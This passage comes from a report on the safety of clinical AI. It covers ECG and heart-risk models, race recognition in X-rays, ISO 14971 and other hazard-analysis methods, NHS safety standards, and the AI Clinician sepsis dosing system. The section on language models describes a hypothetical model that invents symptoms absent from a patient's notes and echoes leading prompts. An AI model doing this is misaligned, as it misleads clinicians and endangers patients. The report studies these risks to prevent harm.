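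The untested patients were harder to judge. Doctors had tested only 38.3% of patients in the highest-risk group. If the model's predictions were right, testing the rest would have produced 2,738 more positive results, in addition to the 266 doctors had found in the same data. The researchers considered this implausible. They then added data from the electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity that doctors had seen but the original model did not include. This lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of patients with an ECG on file, including all those in the highest-risk untested group.

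Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked at what happened to the untested patients instead of trying to guess their missing test results. Emergency guidelines suggest considering a test when the risk of a serious cardiac event within 30 days is above 2%. Among the untested patients in the highest of ten risk bands, 15.6% had such an event or died. This band held only 0.15% of untested patients, but the top four bands together held 6.9%, and the rate in each was high enough to justify considering a test.

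The researchers found that 4.3% of high-risk patients who had not had an ECG had a serious event within 30 days. An ECG is cheap and harmless, so a doctor who suspects a heart attack will order one even for a frail patient. It therefore seems that nobody had suspected a heart problem in these patients, and less likely that doctors had recognized the danger but held back because the patients were too frail for treatment.

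The strongest evidence came from differences between shifts. Patients were more likely to be tested under some triage teams than others, and they did not choose which team was on duty. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts with the most testing were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to die in the following year than those who arrived during the shifts with the least, a reduction of roughly a third. Across all patients, more testing showed no significant benefit.

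This was not a randomized trial, and predicted risk differed slightly between shifts. The comparison also provides no evidence about patients whom no shift would have tested. A second analysis of 4.4 million Medicare visits found both too much and too little testing, though it had no data on shift times or ECGs. The combined evidence supports the model's conclusions about many of the patients it flagged, but a hospital that tested everyone the model rated as high-risk would have overruled many doctors who were right not to test.

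The study also suggests that an unexpected conclusion deserves a second look when it rests on many small clues that matter only in combination, because doctors neglected this kind of information. A simple statistical model with 49 variables best matched the doctors' decisions, while one with 224 best predicted the test results. Doctors weighted the 49 fairly well, although they gave too much importance to striking symptoms such as chest pain.

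### Heart tracings that doctors read as normal

Unlike an emergency visit, an ECG produces a tracing that a cardiologist and a model can both examine. Raghunath, Ulloa Cerna and colleagues (2019), in *Deep neural networks can predict mortality from 12-lead electrocardiogram voltage data*, trained a neural network on tracings from a regional American health system to predict whether the patient would die within a year. They had 1,775,926 ECGs from 397,840 people. The network, which also received the patient's age and sex, had an AUC of 0.85 overall and 0.84 on ECGs that a physician had interpreted as normal.

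Among patients with normal ECGs, median survival was 8 years for those the network predicted would die within a year and 26 years for those it predicted would live. Age probably explains part of the gap, since across all ECGs the patients predicted to die averaged 74 years old and those predicted to live averaged 58. The network still had an AUC of 0.81 on the normal ECGs when it used only the tracing.

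Even so, most of the network's individual predictions of death were wrong. At the cut-off the researchers chose, death within a year followed 21% of the normal ECGs that the network flagged and about 2% of those it did not. The warning therefore identified a high-risk group but did not reliably predict whether any one patient would die. A cardiologist who expected a flagged patient to survive the year would usually be right, but could not conclude from this that the patient was at ordinary risk.

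The researchers also tested whether people could see what the network had found. They showed three cardiologists 401 pairs of normal ECGs, matched for age and sex, in which one patient had died within a year and the other had not. The cardiologists chose correctly 55% to 68% of the time, against 50% for guessing. After studying 240 other pairs with the answers marked, they scored between 50% and 75%. All the pairs came from cases the network had got right, so the test does not fairly compare the cardiologists with the network. It does show that a blinded panel would be a poor judge here, because its members might reject a correct prediction when they could see nothing wrong.

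Raghunath and colleagues used death as the target because records capture it accurately and doctors' opinions are less likely to bias it. However, predicting death doesn't identify the illness, so a doctor who learns that a patient with a normal ECG is likely to die cannot tell whether to look for heart disease or cancer. The review *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for predicting mortality and major adverse cardiovascular events* reports that a later version with 2.3 million ECGs gave similar results for normal tracings, with an AUC of 0.85.

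In a 2026 study in *Nature*, Obermeyer's team trained a network on more than 440,000 Swedish ECGs, linked to death certificates, to predict sudden cardiac death. Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology* describes the results. The network flagged 2.2% of patients, who died suddenly at a rate of 7% a year. The usual test, an ultrasound measurement of how well the heart pumps, flagged a group with a rate of 4.6%. More than 86% of the patients the network flagged were not in that group. The network's predictions also held up on American and Taiwanese data.

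The team then built a second model that gradually altered a low-risk patient's ECG until the first model rated it as high-risk. Most of the changes were familiar to cardiologists, but nobody had previously described one of them, a slight slurring in one part of the tracing. Cardiologists can now look for this sign themselves. Heart scans of some high-risk patients showed faint, widespread scarring that could explain it, but the researchers have not yet confirmed the scarring with biopsies. Sumeet Chugh, a cardiologist outside the study, told Scientific American that much more research was needed before doctors used the finding to choose patients for implanted defibrillators. Obermeyer suggested using it to decide who should have further tests, which would let doctors act on the warning without first having to accept that it is correct.

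None of this shows that patients live longer when doctors receive such warnings, but a trial can test this. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 hospital patients. For a randomly chosen group of patients, the physicians received an AI report on the ECG and a warning if the predicted risk of death was high. Over 90 days, deaths from all causes were 17% lower in this group. Topol, in *When medical AI is lifesaving*, noted that none of the 88 randomized trials of medical AI published until then had reducing deaths as its main goal.

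PH-KSP's *A large scale RCT study in Taiwan* reports that the benefit was largest among patients with high-risk ECGs, who also received more intensive care than similar patients in the comparison group. This makes it plausible that the warnings saved lives, but it does not show which warnings were correct. A flagged patient who survived may have been safe all along, or may have survived because the warning led to better care. Some warnings probably also confirmed what the doctor already feared. Once doctors act on a system's outputs, later deaths are no longer a neutral test of its predictions, because the care patients receive affects who dies. Asthma looked protective in the pneumonia data for the same reason.

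### Recognizing race from an X-ray

A conclusion can be correct and still put patients at risk. Radiologists generally believe they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. For *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained models to do this using three large collections of chest X-rays and several other kinds of image. When tested on collections they had not been trained on, the chest X-ray models had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.98 for Asian, Black and White patients. The models also worked on chest CT scans and, less well, on mammograms.

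The reference standard was patients' self-reported race. Gichoya and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that discrimination depends on social identity, not on genetic ancestry, which clinicians rarely know. By that standard, the models can identify race from medical images. They can also do so with images from other hospitals, so they are unlikely to be relying only on a shortcut specific to one hospital.

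The researchers could not determine how the models did it. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, barely better than chance. Predictions from a patient's diagnoses reached at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the image, which include bone, made little difference. In most cases a ninth of the image was enough. Models also succeeded on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

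The danger is that a model built to find disease could use race without anyone noticing. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that such models more often missed disease in patients from groups that already receive worse care. If the training labels contain past underdiagnosis of Black patients, a model that recognizes race could reproduce it. A radiologist checking the output would see an ordinary X-ray and a plausible result. Gichoya and her colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate any new disparity. Their experiments show that models can recognize race, but not how often diagnostic models use it.

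Lotter reported in 2024 that the settings used to take chest X-rays influence how well models recognize race, and that reducing this influence also reduced underdiagnosis (cited in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, 2026). In ultrasound videos of the heart, models predicted age and sex well across hospitals but did worse on race. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* attributes what success they had in predicting race to other differences between the groups. Models' ability to recognize race may therefore have different sources in different kinds of image.

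Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) reported in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, so a model may still use race even if a hospital deletes the race column from its records. Gichoya and colleagues doubted that developers could remove racial information from X-rays, and recommended that developers compare a model's diagnostic performance across racial groups.

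## Why are unexpected conclusions hard to include in a hazard analysis?

Before selling a medical device, a manufacturer must identify how it could hurt people and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO 14971 sets out the usual steps: define the intended use, identify the hazards, estimate and evaluate each risk, control those that are too high, judge what remains, and keep collecting information once the device is on sale. These steps suit an infusion pump because engineers know from long experience how pumps leak, jam and lose power. In the pneumonia project, nothing malfunctioned, but the result could have led clinicians to send asthmatics home, where some might have died.

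### Intended use

A manufacturer first specifies the intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. The wording matters a great deal for a learned system. The asthma rule, for example, accurately forecasts deaths under the usual care but is dangerous for deciding whom to send home. If a team specifies forecasting as the intended use but its customers plan to use the system for discharge decisions, the team could follow every later step correctly and never find the problem.

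### Identifying hazards

People can only manage a risk they know about. BSI and AAMI point out that teams often identify possible risks from clinical knowledge of the body and the illness, and from experience with similar devices. With AI there may be no similar device to learn from, so hazards are easier to overlook or underestimate.

Clinical knowledge is also of little help in predicting these conclusions, because a group of clinicians is unlikely to think of something that would surprise any competent clinician. The doctors on the pneumonia project could explain the asthma rule once the team showed it to them, but thinking of it beforehand would have been much harder.

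A team has to discover an unexpected conclusion before it can write a specific hazard entry for it. The team can always add a general entry such as "the model gives a wrong prediction", but this is true of every model and does not help anyone choose a risk control. An entry such as "the model underestimates the risk for asthmatics because they received intensive care" is far more useful, because developers can then correct the asthma term and check the predictions for asthmatics separately.

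Teams can do better by asking what could cause an unexpected conclusion. For each input, they could ask whether doctors treat patients differently because of it. A doctor can answer that without guessing what the model has learned. This is manageable for the 46 features in the pneumonia data but impractical for the 16,405 pieces of information in the emergency heart model, and an X-ray has no list of features to go through.

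Correct conclusions are even easier to leave out. Hazard lists mostly contain things that go wrong with the device, but when a doctor dismisses a correct warning, the patient goes untreated even though the device has worked as intended.

### Estimating the risk

Analysts who use ISO 14971 often calculate the probability of harm as P1 × P2, where P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation arises and P2 is the probability that this situation leads to harm.

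When software gives wrong advice, a hazardous situation arises only once a clinician accepts it or is about to. P1 therefore depends on the clinician as well as the software.

Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that clinicians use a system 100,000 times. In 0.5% of uses its output is both wrong and unexpected, clinicians accept 40% of these outputs, and 10% of the accepted ones harm the patient. Then

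P1 = 0.005 × 0.40 = 0.002

P2 = 0.10

Expected harms = 100,000 × 0.002 × 0.10 = 20

If clinicians accept 80% of the wrong outputs instead, P1 doubles and the system harms 40 patients, although nobody has changed the software. Acceptance might rise because a clinic is busier, because a new screen makes the advice look more authoritative, or because the system has been right for months. Improving the software may not make up for this. If an update cuts the error rate from 0.5% to 0.3% but acceptance rises from 40% to 80%, expected harms rise from 20 to 24.

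An acceptance rate of 40% is plausible. In the melanoma experiment, clinicians gave up a correct diagnosis in 44% of the cases where the AI wrongly contradicted it. They were judging pictures of skin lesions, so a manufacturer could not assume the same rate for drug doses in intensive care. Other experiments have measured how often clinicians accept harmful advice, but the manufacturer would still need a figure for its own product and users.

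The error rate is also uncertain. A system that makes such errors in 0.5% of uses has about a 5% chance of making none in 600 test cases, so finding none in a test of that size cannot confidently rule out the rate in the example. The calculation also assumes that the test patients resemble future patients and that the reference standard exposes the errors. Neither assumption would have held if the pneumonia model had been tested on more hospital records.

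A system can have a low overall error rate and still be wrong often in a small group of patients. If it is wrong about half the patients in a group that makes up 1% of the total, and right about everyone else, its overall error rate is 0.5%, but the risk of error for a patient in that group is 100 times higher.

#### Counting the correct outputs

The calculation so far leaves out correct outputs that clinicians reject. Suppose another 0.5% of outputs are unexpected but correct, and that rejecting one also harms the patient 10% of the time.

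| Invented acceptance rates | Harms from accepting wrong outputs | Harms from rejecting right outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of wrong and 40% of right outputs | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 80% of wrong and 80% of right outputs | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 20% of wrong and 70% of right outputs | 10 | 15 | 25 |

The total stays at 50 in the first two cases only because the example has equal numbers of right and wrong surprises and assumes that rejecting a right one is as dangerous as accepting a wrong one. Still, if a general warning about trusting the software too much makes clinicians more sceptical of every surprising output, it prevents some harms and causes others. The total falls only when clinicians get better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, or when the system makes fewer errors.

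A manufacturer could easily leave out of its risk estimate the cases where clinicians reject a correct output. Patients harmed in these cases would have come to harm without the software too, so the rejections look like a missed benefit rather than a danger of the product. A hospital deciding how its staff should use the system would want estimates of both this harm and the harm from following wrong outputs.

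### Evaluation, control and what remains

Next, the manufacturer compares each estimated risk with its own criteria for acceptable risk, under a policy that its top management has to define. This comparison needs a probability, and there may be none for a novel hazard. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2025) describes how manufacturers may then rank the hazard by severity alone. The result then depends on how severe a harm they assume. If they assume the worst possible harm, even a very rare error can make the product look unacceptable, but if they assume a milder one, they may accept an error that could kill someone.

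Manufacturers also set performance targets for the model, separate from the criteria for acceptable risk. ISO's 2026 draft guidance on machine learning recommends setting these targets at the start of development, because developers who have seen the test results might choose targets their model already meets. This is sensible, but it does not protect against an assumption that was wrong from the beginning. For example, the pneumonia rules that met the doctors' target did so only on patients treated in hospital.

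A team can often control a hazard it has found. Developers can, for example, edit the asthma weight or tell users not to rely on the model for asthmatics. They have only general measures against conclusions nobody has foreseen, such as requiring a clinician to confirm each output, displaying an explanation or blocking advice that departs too far from usual practice. Blocking could stop a dangerous dose, but it would also stop a correct recommendation that usual practice had missed. A limit on unusual advice works best when the team already knows that everything beyond it is harmful.

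The manufacturer then judges the overall residual risk and tells users about the significant risks that remain. Hazards that the team never identified are missing from both the judgment and the information given to users. A hospital that receives a short list of residual risks would find it difficult to tell whether the product is safe or the team did not look very hard.

After release, the manufacturer has to collect and review information from real use, which gives it another chance to find what the analysis missed and update its safety case. But people report what they recognize as a failure. If an asthmatic with pneumonia died after being sent home on a model's advice, the doctor might attribute the death to pneumonia alone. A doctor who dismissed a correct warning might even report it as a false alarm.

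### What the machine learning guides add

Two guides help manufacturers apply ISO 14971 to machine learning. BS/AAMI 34971, from BSI and AAMI, took effect on 31 May 2023. It adds no new process or requirements to ISO 14971. Its tables give examples of hazards related to machine learning, the events that can lead to harm, and possible risk controls.

The guide's introduction describes image software trained to tell wolves from huskies. Many of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the software used the snow to tell the animals apart. Such an example can prompt a team to look for shortcuts, but the team still has to discover that its own X-rays differ in lettering or in how the patients stand.

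The newer guide, ISO/TS 24971-2, published in June 2026, also leaves the process unchanged. According to BSI, which sells a British edition, the guide covers topics including explainability, model drift (a loss of accuracy over time), continuous learning and autonomy in more depth than earlier guidance. The final draft had separate annexes on bias, examples of hazards, identifying hazards and autonomy.

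For unexpected conclusions, the draft's most useful advice is probably about who should do the analysis. ISO recommends including people who understand machine learning, software testing, usability and the clinical workflow. The team should also know "what the data actually mean in clinical practice". For example, a data scientist sees a column marked "asthma", but a doctor from one of the hospitals might know how its staff treated those patients. Usability specialists should consider how explanations affect use of the device, including how users might misinterpret its output, because this directly affects the acceptance rate in P1.

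The guidance's exclusion of large language models and generative AI came late. It appeared in the second draft, in February 2026, and was not mentioned in ISO's summary of the draft put to a vote in August 2025. Manufacturers of the excluded devices can still follow ISO 14971 itself.

### Three ways to look for hazards

Under ISO 14971, manufacturers choose how to search for hazards. The available methods have different starting points, which affect whether the analysis includes an unexpected conclusion.

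#### Failure mode analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through the parts of a system and asks how each could fail and what would happen next. Teams often score each failure by how severe, how frequent and how hard to detect it is, then multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. Engineers have used the method since the 1940s.

FMEA can deal with a missing laboratory value or a crashed server. The asthma rule fits less well because no part failed. The team could list "model learns a misleading relation" as a failure of training, but it would still have to find the relation. The detection score can also mislead, because a surprising output stands out but a clinician who notices it may still accept it.

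#### HAZOP

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, uses guidewords to prompt people to imagine problems. A team studying a chemical plant might combine "more" or "less" with "flow" and ask what could cause each deviation.

In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) applied guidewords to a system they are developing for people with type 2 diabetes. The system uses recent test results to predict whether a patient has a high or low risk of a complication, such as a heart attack, over the next six months. It is meant to provide an independent second opinion during a consultation. The researchers mapped the work of everyone involved, from the staff who recorded the training data to the clinician and patient, and applied guidewords such as "insufficient", "incorrect" and "conflict" to each task.

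"Conflict" produced two entries, one for a false prediction that affects the clinician's decision and one for a correct prediction that conflicts with the clinician's judgment. The second entry makes disagreement a safety problem even when the software is right. The team did not have to guess which patients the software and the clinician would disagree about.

However, Ryan and colleagues propose the same measures for both entries: use the explanation, follow the patient's progress to assess the system over time, and give priority to clinical expertise. Giving priority to clinical expertise helps when the software is wrong, but it could also lead the clinician to reject a correct prediction. Following patients may eventually show whether the clinician or the software tends to be right, but too late to help the first patients.

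The system explains a prediction by listing the features that most influenced it, such as body mass index. Ryan and colleagues warn that some features could have a similar influence whether the predicted risk is high or low, so the clinician may learn little from the list.

Their analysis also showed that much of the work of controlling risk falls on the clinician. For four of the seven problems in the published extract, the listed measures include giving priority to clinical expertise, and some also call for a discussion with the patient. These tasks take up consultation time. The researchers worry that the clinician could become a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for faults that others introduced during development.

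#### STPA and PHASE

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with the losses that people want to prevent. It then examines how the people, software and organisations in a system control one another, because an accident can happen even if each of them works as intended.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried the method on three AI systems, including a Dutch project to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies. An analysis has four steps, which the sepsis warning can illustrate:

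1. The analysts list losses and the hazards that could cause them. The losses here included a baby's death or injury, wasted time, harm to the physician's reputation and a breach of privacy.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and what information comes back. For example, the physician orders tests and the software sends warnings.
3. For each action, they ask whether it could be unsafe to take it, to omit it, to take it too early or too late, or to continue it for too long or too short a time. A physician might fail to order a blood test when the baby has sepsis.
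4. They look for reasons why this might happen. The software could miss the infection, or the physician could misunderstand a correct warning.

Analysts can find the missing blood test without knowing what the model has learned. They can then list a warning that the clinician did not believe as one of its causes, in the same analysis as a missed infection. Rismani and colleagues note that an audit of the model alone could find acceptable accuracy but miss the danger that a clinician misreads the warning or trusts it too much.

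The diagram can also show when a clinician can no longer refuse. If a hospital requires physicians to act on every warning, the software in effect controls the physician, even if its manual describes it as decision support. In the invented example above, an acceptance rate of 100% would raise the number of patients harmed by wrong outputs from 20 to 50.

Rismani and her colleagues used their experience to adapt STPA for AI, calling the result PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). PHASE covers a wider range of losses, including harm to privacy and autonomy, and accounts for software that advises in one setting and controls in another. It also covers hazards that arise when retraining, updates or wider use change what a system can do faster than its safeguards change.

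STPA still would not have revealed that the pneumonia model rated asthmatics as low-risk. It could have led analysts to ask what would happen if a doctor sent home a patient who needed intensive care, and this might have prompted someone to check the patients doctors worry about most. But analysts would have had to look inside the model or examine its predictions for asthmatics to find the rule.

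#### Does any method find more hazards?

No published trial seems to have compared the hazards that separate teams find when they use different methods on the same clinical AI. The case for each method rests mainly on reasoning and worked examples.

Ryan and colleagues report that their analysis found some missing roles and tasks, and that experts and peer reviewers examined the work. They have not shown that the analysis prevented an accident. Rismani and colleagues conducted three case studies and a pilot with graduate students. The lead author did the analyses and checked the hazards against the literature and with experts, but had no team using FMEA for comparison. The researchers also acknowledge that the result depends on the analysts, who can choose to leave things out. They suggest having several people do the analysis and compare their lists.

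Hazard analysis methods would be difficult to test fairly because nobody has a complete list of a real system's hazards. Researchers could instead give teams a model with a known fault, such as the asthma rule, without telling them about it, and record which teams found it. They would also need to count how many harmless relations each team flagged, since a method that flags every relation as dangerous will find every fault.

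### The NHS hazard log

The National Health Service (NHS) in England has two clinical safety standards for health IT, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy and use their systems. A manufacturer must appoint a clinical safety officer and keep safety records throughout development, including a safety case and a hazard log. According to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, the hazard log must follow each hazard from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring.

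Separate records from the manufacturer and the hospital could help with unexpected conclusions, because the manufacturer knows more about the model and the hospital knows more about its own staff and patients. The manufacturer could record how often the system was wrong in testing. The hospital could record how its doctors respond to the advice and whether its patients differ from those in the training data.

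The current versions of both standards date from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that they do not adequately address the new risks of AI. NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety specialists between January and July 2025. All the groups wanted the standards to stay mandatory and identified important gaps, including the governance of AI.

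The public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, as announced in NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. NHS England plans to publish a report on the responses and its approach to revising the standards. The revised standards may carry more legal weight. Health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current standards, but changes in the law now allow a duty to comply, which can extend to IT suppliers.

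#### Putting explanations in the log

*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes adding explanations of a model's behaviour to these records without waiting for new standards. SHAP, one method for producing such explanations, estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. Averaging the results over many patients shows which inputs the model relies on most.

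Gigiu gives the example of a simulated sepsis warning system. The SHAP results showed that the model relied heavily on age and white blood cell count, and too little on breathing rate and lactate, a substance in the blood that can rise in sepsis. This suggested that it might miss patients with unusual symptoms. The safety team entered the problem in the hazard log, carried out a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), added data, retrained the model, and then planned regular checks for changes in what the model relied on.

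This addresses the main weakness in hazard identification, because the team does not have to imagine the relation before looking for it. A similar summary of the pneumonia model could have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk, and a doctor reading the log might have objected.

The proposal is less helpful when an unexpected conclusion is correct. One of its checks is whether the model's reasons match what clinicians expect. A model that had found a real but unfamiliar sign of disease would fail this check, and one whose reason was familiar but mistaken could pass it. Gigiu treats explanations as supporting evidence, to be used alongside tests of performance, bias and safety. Nobody has yet shown that the approach works in a hospital. SHAP may also be little help with a model that reads images if the explanation is only a highlighted patch of lung.

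### Language models without a fixed use

Every step of ISO 14971 depends on an intended use, which is hard to define for a general-purpose language model. Onitiu and her colleagues examine this problem under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, using a hypothetical language model that helps general practitioners decide whether to refer patients for suspected lung cancer. A doctor can upload records and a chest X-ray and type a question. The manufacturer intends the model for patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms, and not for emergencies.

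Unlike a risk predictor with a fixed output, the model lets doctors ask about diseases that the manufacturer may not have covered in its hazard analysis. For example, one doctor might ask it to look for signs of lung cancer, while another, with the same software and the same kind of patient, asks it to rule out a lung abscess. The second question extends the model's use beyond cancer to other lung diseases, and the manufacturer may have no evidence about how often the model gets these wrong.

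Whether a doctor gets an unexpected answer also depends on how they word the question. A doctor who suspects an abscess may mention only the findings that point to one. Onitiu and colleagues warn that the model may then follow the pattern in the prompt, and so could confirm a mistake that a second opinion should have challenged. A manufacturer estimating P1 would need to know how doctors phrase their questions as well as how they respond to the answers.

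In the same example, the model invents symptoms of pneumonia that are not in the patient's notes and uses them to diagnose empyema, a collection of pus around the lung. The reasoning may be sound, since those symptoms could point to empyema. A doctor who checked only the reasoning, and not the notes, would miss the error. Training the model on human ratings of its answers can discourage obvious falsehoods, but the raters may also miss a plausible invention.

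Onitiu and colleagues suggest that manufacturers define the intended use only after exploring what the model can do, how different users might question it, and for which tasks they can control the risks. For the lung cancer tool, this could mean specifying which questions doctors may ask and how they should phrase them, and making the model refuse any others. The manufacturer would also monitor the model's answers once it is in use. The researchers present this as an addition to the existing process and have not tested it on a real product. Narrowing what the model may do would make the hazard analysis more manageable, but the manufacturer would then have to show that the model refuses questions outside those limits.

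## How was hazard analysis done for an AI that recommends sepsis treatment?

The AI Clinician's developers, its critics and a group of safety engineers have all published work on it, so readers can follow the system from its design to its first studies in hospitals.

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. The blood vessels relax, blood pressure falls and the organs get too little oxygen. Doctors give antibiotics for the infection and try to restore the pressure with intravenous fluids, which add volume to the bloodstream, and vasopressors such as noradrenaline, which narrow the vessels and make the heart contract more strongly. They usually guide this treatment by the mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat. In the traditional approach, as Habli and colleagues describe it, doctors aimed for more than 65 millimetres of mercury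 (mmHg), gave fluids until the patient stopped improving, and then added vasopressors if the patient was still in shock.

Fluids and vasopressors can both do harm. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) cite evidence that up to two-thirds of sepsis patients end up with too much fluid, and that high doses of vasopressors are associated with more deaths. Doctors still disagree about how to balance the two, so an unusual dose is not obviously a mistake.

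### How the system chooses a dose

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) set out to learn from doctors' past decisions which doses led to survival. They modelled treatment as a Markov decision process, in which a patient moves from one state to another with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action taken.

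A clustering algorithm grouped similar four-hour blocks of patient data into the system's 750 patient states, using 48 features that included vital signs, laboratory results, age and the fluids already given. An action combines one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, which gives 25 possible actions. The developers estimated T(s′ | s, a), the probability that a patient in state s who receives action a will be in state s′ four hours later, by counting transitions between states in the records.

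The only reward comes at the end. It is +100 if the patient is alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and −100 if not. The value of an action is then

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + 0.99 × max Q(s′, a′)]

The sum runs over all the states the patient might move to, R is the reward for reaching a state, and the maximum is the value of the best action available there. The factor of 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. The computer begins with arbitrary doses and improves them until no change raises the value. The finished policy is a table with one recommended action for each state. As a precaution, the developers excluded from each state the actions that doctors had rarely taken in it.

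The system was tested on 79,073 admissions to other American intensive care units. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. Patients had received vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time if doctors had followed the system. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

This last result is weaker support than it appears, because sicker patients tend to get more treatment. A patient who received much more fluid than the system advised may have been in greater danger from the start. The comparison also averaged the difference in dose over each patient's stay. The developers later acknowledged that a patient who received a litre more than advised and later a litre less would therefore count as having followed the advice.

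### Waterlogged patients and sudden changes

Because the policy is a table of states, only the 48 features can affect a recommendation. They include the recorded fluid balance, but not visible swelling or the fluid lost through sweat and breath, so the system can miss that a patient has too much fluid. Habli and colleagues also point out that a doctor may ignore a wildly abnormal blood result as a probable laboratory error, while the software may treat it as accurate.

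The policy can recommend sudden changes in dose because it depends only on the patient's present state. The features describing that state partly reflect recent treatment, but the reward does not discourage large changes in dose. If a small change in test results moves a patient into a neighbouring cluster, the recommended vasopressor dose could go from the highest level to none. Vasopressors act almost at once, so stopping them abruptly could make blood pressure collapse, and a large increase could raise it dangerously.

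*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020) and *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and Burden, 2021) address this problem of sudden dose changes. The 2021 paper used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network replaces the table, and began by modelling the clinical workflow around the software. The workflow matters because a dose that is reasonable for a patient just starting vasopressors may be dangerous for one who has been on a high dose all night.

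To discourage jumps in dose, developers can reduce the reward in proportion to the size of the change. They must then include the previous dose in the patient's state, since the same recommendation can be a jump for one patient and no change for another. The penalty also discourages large increases that a patient may need straight away, such as when blood pressure suddenly collapses.

### The dispute over normal blood pressure

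Four months after the AI Clinician appeared, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) argued in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the system could harm patients. One of their concerns was that it might recommend vasopressors for people with normal blood pressure, which they considered harmful by any accepted standard.

They traced this danger to the four-hour blocks. Within one block, a patient's blood pressure can plummet and then recover after a doctor starts vasopressors. The block's summary may then show a normal pressure and a dose of vasopressor, so the system could learn that the drug suits patients with normal pressure. The reward would not correct this mistake, because it depends only on survival at 90 days, not on whether a dose brought the pressure into a safe range.

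Jeter and colleagues asked for the developers' code in October 2018 but did not receive a link to it until February 2019, so they built their own version. It used data from 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, divided into one-hour blocks. They published the course of one patient whose blood pressure was below 65 for much of a 15-hour period while their version recommended no treatment. They did not show a case of the opposite problem, in which a patient with normal blood pressure is given vasopressors they do not need, but inferred that danger from the design.

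The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They objected that the critics had tested a different model on a different group of patients and had picked a single case. The doctors in that case had also tolerated a pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressors, which suggests that the record lacked an important fact about the patient. The developers conceded that four-hour blocks were coarse and that the system might have learned some wrong decisions. They called the system a proof of concept that was not ready for clinical use.

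The developers also defended the unusual advice. They argued that giving more patients a low dose of vasopressor and less fluid might be better than usual practice, and that judging the system by what doctors already do would rule this out in advance. They cited a randomised trial in which earlier vasopressors brought shock under control more often. But the patients in that trial had septic shock, so it is weak evidence about patients with normal blood pressure. Controlling shock is also a short-term result, and elsewhere in their reply the developers warned that improving short-term measurements can worsen long-term survival.

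As further reassurance, they reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time. In the other 237 states, nearly a third, the system recommended something doctors had done in at most one case in 20. Some of these recommendations could be improvements and others mistakes, but it is hard to tell which because doctors so rarely took these actions.

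### What past records can show about a new policy

Nobody had treated patients according to the AI Clinician's advice, so the developers estimated its value from patients whom doctors had treated in their own way. This is called off-policy evaluation. Their method, weighted importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to resemble the advice. At each step, the patient's weight is multiplied by

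(probability of the dose under the new policy) / (probability of the dose under the doctors' policy)

The developers gave the recommended action a probability of 99% and the other 24 actions a total of 1%. If that 1% is spread evenly, a single dose that differs from the recommendation cuts a patient's statistical weight by a factor of about 2,400, other things being equal.

Stays in the original data averaged about 14 steps. If a doctor's choice matched the recommendation half the time, independently at each step, only about one patient in 16,000 would match throughout, or about five of the 79,073 test patients. Real matches would not be independent, but the example shows how an estimate from a large database can rest on very few patients. Komorowski and colleagues accept that when the system and the doctors differ, "little inference can be drawn" about which was right, so the method provides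 the least evidence about the recommendations that doctors would find most surprising.

The evaluation method can also overrate a bad policy. In most of the developers' 500 versions of the model, a policy of giving no fluids or vasopressors to anyone scored higher than the doctors' actual treatment. Jeter and colleagues thought this absurd result called the whole evaluation into question. The developers explained that the method scores such a policy only on patients who received neither treatment, who were the healthiest. They argued that their own policy could not have benefited this way, because it gave vasopressors more often than the doctors did. This is a fair answer to the charge that their policy had learned to do nothing, but the policy could still have been overrated if it differed from the doctors mainly on patients who were likely to die, because the method would then largely exclude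 those patients from its score.

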